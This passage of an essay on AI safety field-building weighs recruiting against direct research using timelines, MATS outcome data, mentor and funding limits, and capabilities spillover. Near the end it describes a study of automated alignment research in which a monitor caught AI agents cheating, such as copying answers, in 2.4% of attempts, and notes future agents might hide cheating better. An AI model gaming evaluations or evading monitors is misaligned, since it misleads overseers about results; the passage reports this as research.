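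Employers could supply the missing information about jobs. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they make an offer, who else was on the shortlist and what they would have done if the person they chose had not applied. If they would usually have left the post empty or hired someone much weaker, the field is short of people. If they usually had another good candidate, more training won't add many researchers until somebody pays for more jobs.

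University groups offer another test, because they start in different years and sometimes collapse when their organisers leave. Rose found that respondents credited the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard with 40–55% of the impact they attributed to all effective altruism groups, including those outside universities. If those groups caused people to enter the field, the number of graduates entering it should rise after a group starts and fall after it closes, compared with similar universities in the same years. Groups may start where interest is already growing, so closures caused by an organiser's graduation would be more convincing evidence than openings.

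None of this covers the 804 papers without a link. The simplest way to cover them would be to ask a random sample of the researchers whose first safety paper is among them what led them to the topic, what they would have worked on otherwise, and which earlier papers they relied on. Their answers would have the usual weaknesses of self-reports, but they would come from people Coefficient Giving's surveys probably missed.

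## Whether recruits still have time to contribute

A recruit who would never have joined the field without a training programme still adds nothing if the deadline comes before their first useful work. A few years of training made little difference when Ord put most of the risk from AI 25 to 35 years away, but they matter a lot to someone who expects the deadline in 2028. Since early 2025, people in the field have been arguing about who is still worth recruiting.

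### Moving researchers into recruiting

In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, from March 2026, Bergal says she thinks many of the marginal hires at safety organisations (roughly, the last people they take on) would do more good by founding capacity-building organisations or joining them early. The safety organisations she names are Apollo, Redwood, METR, RAND, GovAI, Epoch, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic's safety teams.

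This is right only if a marginal hire's own research isn't too valuable and people's careers can be changed on purpose. The first condition is plausible when the employer has a runner-up who is nearly as good, because the field then loses only the difference between them. For the second, Bergal cites Coefficient Giving's survey and the career stories she collected. She adds that courses and events can have a sizeable effect without being exceptionally good, whereas most people who write or make videos about AI risk should expect a small audience.

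The marginal hires also have to be good at recruiting. Bergal looks for people who are entrepreneurial, socially skilled, or good at operations or communication, and a strong research record is little evidence of most of these. When she put her claim to Shlegeris, he said he didn't know how many of the hires had the ability, but that those who did should strongly consider using it. If one in twenty has it, Bergal's claim is useful career advice for a few people, but if half do, safety organisations are badly misallocating their staff.

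Bergal says she has no rigorous way to compare field-building with direct research. In 2021 she split her time between grants for technical research and grants for capacity-building, and came to think her work on the latter was several times as valuable, perhaps ten times. She now thinks the technical grants on offer have improved a lot, so even in her judgement the advantage can change.

### The case for a deadline

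*Advice for AI safety university group organizers* (2025), which came out of a January workshop for student organisers in Berkeley, argues that "fieldbuilding is on a deadline". Its reasoning is that once AI can do 99% of the jobs people now do remotely, AI systems will do the alignment research and human safety researchers will be largely obsolete.

It recommends that groups focus on graduate students, professors and skilled researchers who could have a meaningful impact within two to three years. It says technically skilled students who can't contribute to technical safety within three years should consider governance, where there is less existing work to catch up on. It also advises organisers who already do impactful research to protect their research time, which is nearly the opposite of Bergal's advice. Its reason is that the most impactful careers from these groups have often been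 the organisers' own.

The argument applies most strongly to recruiting undergraduates. With five years left, a student who first finishes a four-year degree has one year to contribute. But some students start before they graduate. Kaufman took time off from Harvard to work at Redwood. Max Nadeau, whose story Bergal also collected, had three weeks to learn the material for a teaching job at a Redwood bootcamp, and the job turned into an internship. One reader of the 2025 advice thought undergraduates would often look more promising than graduate students over a two-year window, since people with little experience in AI safety had produced some of its best work.

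An older objection, which doesn't depend on timelines, is that it is difficult to sustain a community around a cause in which fewer than 1% of members will get jobs (*Many university community builders are considering pivoting their groups hard towards AI*). This is a reason to run a selective programme instead of a large club, but not necessarily a reason to stop. Spending a year organising a club of 200 may still be worthwhile if it produces one extra researcher.

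A commenter on Bergal's post made a more worrying version of the deadline argument. The commenter expects AI to outperform top human experts in 2028, and wrote that perhaps half the people who start on AI safety in the next year will always lag behind frontier AI systems in research ability. On this view, each recruit has until AI can do that recruit's work, and the least experienced people run out of time first.

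Some replies argued that people, including some university students, often do useful work within a year of first getting involved, so short timelines count mainly against programmes for school pupils. Others argued that very little of what people in AI safety achieve comes from their research, and that more comes from helping others understand the risk or from building tools that help governments and companies coordinate. The original commenter agreed that the argument from short timelines applies much less to policy and communications, but expected that AI agents would soon be able to manage other AI agents as well as people without some minimum of context could.

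### How long recruits take

Estimates of training time differ partly because people measure from different starting points. Marius Hobbhahn received a copy of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on AI risk, in his first week at university in 2015. He started safety research about seven years later, in 2022, joined MATS in early 2023 and founded Apollo Research very soon after. A funder needs an estimate that starts from what they pay for, whether that is books or fellowships.

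The best data cover the last step. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers 36 people who stayed for another four months after the ten-week main programme. About five months after the extension ended, 18 of them answered a survey. Eleven were working full time on AI safety, four were doing some safety work and three had no paid work. So most of the respondents were contributing roughly a year after they joined MATS. However, a third of the respondents were doing independent research, and only one to three had found a job at an established safety organisation (the retrospective gives two different figures).

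Publications show a similar lag. In a 2025 alumni survey by MATS, 36% of respondents from the newest cohorts had published something since the programme, compared with 73% from the cohorts about six months earlier. Successful alumni are more likely to respond, so the difference between the cohorts is more informative than either percentage.

MATS fellows are rarely beginners. Kidd says the programme focuses more on speeding up people's development as researchers than on converting people to the field, because producing a researcher takes a long time, many drop out, and people learn much of what they need through apprenticeship with a small number of mentors. One university organiser thinks a very junior student needs at least three years to reach an organisation that does good research, even if a student group can shorten the path by about a year.

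There is much less evidence for programmes other than MATS. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that fellowships seem to be the default way into technical research, yet little is known about what share of participants build careers in the field. MATS is prestigious and probably places its fellows better than most programmes do. Any estimate of the lag for participants in courses such as BlueDot's or bootcamps such as ARENA is a guess, because there are no similar follow-ups for them.

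We can still ask how productive a recruiter would have to be. Suppose a year of recruiting adds n people who would not otherwise have joined, each of whom starts useful work after L years. With a known deadline T years away, recruiting beats a year of direct work if

n × (T − L) > 1

The table gives the break-even value of n if recruits are as productive as the recruiter, stay until the deadline and don't bring in anyone else. The lags are rough guesses, based loosely on the cases above.

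| Audience | Lag | Deadline in 1 year | Deadline in 3 years | Deadline in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced people changing topic | 6 months | 2 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| Graduate students and the strongest undergraduates | 1 year | never | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Undergraduates who need more training | 2 years | never | 1 | 0.33 |
| Beginners | 3 years | never | never | 0.5 |
| School pupils who first finish a degree | 5 years or more | never | never | never |

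With one year left, recruiting is worthwhile only if each recruiter brings in more than two experienced people. With three years left, the 2025 advice to favour people who can contribute quickly looks right, though one extra undergraduate per year of effort is enough to break even. With five years left, a programme for complete beginners needs to add only one researcher for every two years of staff time. That standard is not hard to meet unless most participants would have joined anyway or leave before the deadline.

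### What current forecasts leave

*Advice for AI safety university group organizers* cites a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines. He gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do 99% of remote jobs by the end of 2027, including 19% for 2025 and 19% for 2026. If this doesn't happen by the end of 2026, simply removing those two years and scaling up the rest moves the median to 2032. There would then be an 81% chance of at least one more year from the end of 2026, 61% of at least three and 52% of at least five.

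This calculation shows that much of the probability in a forecast of very fast progress can fall after the dates it is best known for. Even on these odds, a beginner who needs three years has a better than even chance of contributing something. Kokotajlo has presumably revised his forecast for other reasons since, and rapid progress might well justify putting more weight on the next few years than the calculation does.

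OpenAI's plans are faster. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about 17 months from now. A student who needs a year of training would have about five months to contribute before then. However, this date is a target rather than a forecast, and OpenAI has commercial reasons to sound confident. Even if OpenAI meets the target, everyone else's work would not immediately become useless.

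Ord's median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI is 2038. He gives a one in five chance that it arrives within five years, which leaves an 80% chance that even a recruit who takes five years to start contributing will have time to do some work. Ajeya Cotra, another forecaster, has moved towards shorter timelines. In November 2023 her median estimate for the automation of remote jobs was 13 years away, but by January 2025 she thought progress on tasks that take experts several hours was almost twice as fast as she had expected.

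These odds slightly overstate the value of slow training, because an extra person matters more if the deadline comes early and others have done less work. Funders can plan for more than one date. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking reports shorter timelines than before but thinks most of its work is worth doing even if timelines are long. One team plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while the others hedge across different dates.

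### More applicants than places

A recruit with enough time still needs a mentor and, usually, a salary. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* said the MATS acceptance rate was 33% in summer 2022 and later fell to 4.3% of first-stage applicants. The rate for summer 2026 was about 5.5%.

Applications to MATS have recently grown by about 80% a year, while the amount of research talent deployed has grown by about 25%. At those rates, after three years there would be nearly six times as many applications but only about twice as many people doing research. One person can apply to several programmes, and public interest in AI can bring in applicants within weeks, whereas producing an experienced supervisor takes years.

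A simple model illustrates how much the supply of mentors can limit growth. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. Suppose a programme of that size runs two cohorts a year, and one fellow in ten becomes a mentor three years later. If no mentors join from elsewhere or leave, the number of mentors, and so of fellows, can grow by only about 16% a year, however many people apply. If one fellow in five became a mentor, it could grow by about 25% a year. A programme that helps good researchers become supervisors could therefore do more for growth than an advertising campaign. Mentor numbers may not be the main limit at MATS itself, since applications from would-be mentors have grown even faster than those from would-be fellows. However, not everyone who volunteers to supervise does it well.

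Jobs are another limit. Nearly all the scholars in the Spring 2024 extension hoped to join an existing safety organisation, and the retrospective found no clear case of someone who planned to join a frontier AI company and then did. It attributes this partly to there being fewer positions than interested researchers. Yet posts can stay empty for months while hundreds of people apply. One applicant with senior experience elsewhere went through eight stages over eight months for a role managing a small team. In the table above, adding eight months to the lag of an experienced recruit raises the break-even number from 0.4 to 0.55 when the deadline is three years away. For such recruits, faster hiring would therefore help as much as a much shorter training course.

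The quality of recruits is also disputed. Someone in the same discussion complains that half the people finishing a MATS programme couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk, and that they were worse contributors than the early cohorts. *AI safety undervalues founders* answers that growth need not lower the average, because most smart people don't work on AI safety, and that a larger field would probably achieve more even if the average did fall. The second argument fails if weaker recruits take up mentors' time or if employers can no longer tell who is good. A research programme can also reasonably train good engineers who know little about AI strategy, if someone else sets their direction.

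### Money, grantmakers and founders

Funding once clearly limited the field, but it has been growing faster than the number of researchers. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. It says staff time is now its main constraint, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

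A shortage of grantmakers makes some recruits unusually valuable. If one new grantmaker can responsibly direct $30 million in a year, and a researcher costs $300,000 a year including computing power, the grantmaker funds 100 researcher-years. Most of that is not the grantmaker's own contribution, since the money might otherwise be spent a year later or by somebody else. But if the money would have sat unused until after the deadline, the grantmaker can be credited with nearly all of those researcher-years. Some people doubt that the shortage is so severe, and one said he could immediately name five organisations able to use another $10 million each. The funder's side replied that such groups may already have grants on the way, or that any extra money may only go to projects below the funder's standard.

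Founders can relieve the shortage of jobs. *Apply to MATS 9.0* reports that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work on AI safety or security, and that 10% co-founded safety organisations that are still active. If 10 out of 100 alumni start five organisations, and each organisation hires 18 more people, they create enough jobs for the other 90. Hobbhahn says that Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without MATS, where he developed his research agenda and found his first colleagues. If a programme produces one such organisation, its average placement rate leaves out most of its value.

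Coefficient Giving has started Project Tailwind to find and fund founders, and thinks many people now at frontier AI companies could have more impact by starting their own projects. Recruiting them takes less time than training founders from scratch. A commenter on Bergal's post suggested insurance for people who leave a good job to start a field-building project. It would pay them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if they fail and can't find another decent job. It would cost at most $300,000 a person, and the commenter expected most people to need only a few months of it.

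New organisations also take time to set up, so the same deadline applies to them. Coefficient Giving argues that a grant today is worth more than the same grant in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan. If many new donors arrive in 2028, the organisations that can use their money will mostly be those that exist by then.

### Recruits who make AI more powerful

Training that helps someone do safety research can also get them a job making AI more capable. If enough recruits take such jobs, the programme leaves less time for safety research.

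Few MATS alumni seem to go into capabilities work. The alumni analysis by utilistrutil found that 1.4% of respondents, one person out of 72, worked in capabilities. Two more reported such work after the cut-off for the statistics. Of the three, one described the job as a mixture of alignment and pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), and another was working on start-ups meant to boost safety. A later figure from the MATS side of the discussion under Bergal's post is less favourable, with eight alumni employed in safety for every one in capabilities.

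The usual defence is that safety is a much smaller field than capabilities. In an example from the same discussion, a programme sends 500 people to each side when there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1. The MATS commenter thinks one typical new safety researcher probably offsets about 100 new capabilities researchers, though ten would also be plausible. If the programme produced eight safety researchers for each capabilities researcher, they would far more than offset the added capabilities work on either figure.

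The work a programme adds, compared with the work lost if it brings the deadline forward, matters more than the ratio of researchers. A field of 1,100 people loses about three person-years of work for each day earlier the deadline comes. A programme that adds 100 researcher-years would therefore reduce total work only if it brought the deadline forward by more than about 33 days. If the field had 5,000 people by then, about a week would be enough to cancel the gain. A handful of ordinary engineers seems very unlikely to speed up the whole industry by a month, but an exceptional founder might.

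The history of the AI companies is therefore the critics' strongest evidence. One commenter argued that the foundings of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were loosely the result of capacity-building around existential risk, and that if we count them, such work has probably done great net harm so far. Bergal replied that anyone who counts those companies as a harm should also count the wider movement concerned with catastrophic risk as a benefit. She thinks that without it the world would face the same risks with less awareness and less time to prepare.

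It is very hard to know what would have happened without the companies. Her other reply is more useful for a decision made now. She argues that so much money and talent goes into AI for ordinary commercial reasons that another recruit can't speed it up as much as an early one could. This doesn't address the possibility that safety research itself speeds up AI by making it more useful, an effect that can't be detected by counting job titles.

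### Alignment research by AI systems

The deadline argument assumes that AI will eventually do safety research better than people. This has started to happen. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that its AI agents had outperformed human researchers on the open problem of training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. A larger experiment followed in August.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), gave AI agents ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce in small open models:

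- sycophancy, deception, hallucination and concealing uncertainty
- giving in to jailbreaks, and following instructions hidden in the data a model processes
- power seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success)
- social bias and privacy violations

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up and submitted its code to a monitor, which checked for rule-breaking such as copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and saw its scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents shared their results, so later attempts could build on earlier ones.

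The researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score each method closed. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved on the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods they selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year in technical AI safety, and 2.5 years on average, spent up to eight hours each devising methods. Each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. In the four cases where a human idea both improved safety and preserved the model's abilities, the agents overtook it after 8.6 hours on average. Running five agents for that long cost roughly $170, at about $4 an hour each, excluding the cost of training the models.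 The researchers received $150 an hour.

The AI had an advantage because the people couldn't test an idea and revise it, while the AI result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the results as a direct comparison. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the AI methods closed 85% of the gap for deception and the human ones 20%. But the human figure is the average of six people's proposals, and the best AI method was only 20% better than the best human one.

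The study also covers only the part of alignment research that has good tests. Chen and colleagues warn that the agents have no measure to improve when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark, and that progress will be slower on failures that appear only over days of work. The check on the models' abilities was fairly loose. Models passed it even though their scores for following instructions fell on all ten failures, by about 10 to 12 points on five of them. The monitor caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. None of those cases became a reported result, but future agents might try harder to hide their cheating.

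Even with these limits, the experiment is bad news for recruits whose main contribution would be trying known methods on well-measured problems, which is a natural first project for a newcomer. OpenAI claims its own systems can also do this kind of work. By the company's measurements, they now amount to an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

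### Substitutes or people to supervise

If AI systems do the same work as recruits, they add outside growth. As in the earlier comparison between a year of research and a year of recruiting, that growth changes the choice only if the deadline is uncertain. In that case, most of the AI labour comes in scenarios with later deadlines, where recruits would have contributed most.

Alternatively, AI labour may need people to choose its problems and check its results. Suppose the field has 1,000 people and AI multiplies its output by ten. If AI replaces human work, another person adds only one person's worth of output, which is one part in 10,000. If the number of people available to supervise AI limits how much it can do, another person adds ten people's worth, which is one part in 1,000, the same as before AI arrived.

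Suppose the field stays the same size and the deadline is equally likely to be three or ten years away. A year of recruiting adds 0.3 people, who start after one year. AI labour arrives after year three and increases the total work done by year ten tenfold. The scores weight each deadline by its probability divided by total work, and a score above one favours recruiting.

| Role of AI labour | Score for recruiting |
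|---|---|
| No AI labour | 1.08 |
| AI replaces human researchers | 0.66 |
| AI needs human supervisors, and recruits can supervise after one year | 1.45 |
| AI needs human supervisors, and recruits can supervise after four years | 0.73 |

So even if human supervision is the scarce input, a training programme helps only if its graduates learn to supervise in time. (The last row assumes that they contribute nothing before then.)

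The evidence is mixed. At OpenAI, agents did 3.1 workdays of effort for each human workday by mid-August 2026, up from less than one before June. This figure measures hours of work rather than results. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' output, and people set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the work that is hardest to automate, and it expects that work to become the bottleneck.

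Chen and colleagues found less need for human direction. They compared 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own, and the two groups performed about equally well. So the ability to choose a method doesn't seem to be scarce, at least on problems with clear scores. But people had selected the ten failures, chosen benchmarks to measure them, and inspected the benchmarks by hand. The researchers suggest that humans could build the tests, let agents search for promising methods, and then refine what the agents find.

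On present evidence, the best people to recruit are those who can soon judge whether a result is real or turn a vague danger into something measurable. Many are already experienced researchers in other fields. Coefficient Giving recently approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman establish an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The approval came 12 days after the first conversation. A first-year student could also become good at this work, and might learn faster with AI tools than earlier students did, but a programme for such students assumes they will have enough time to train and contribute.
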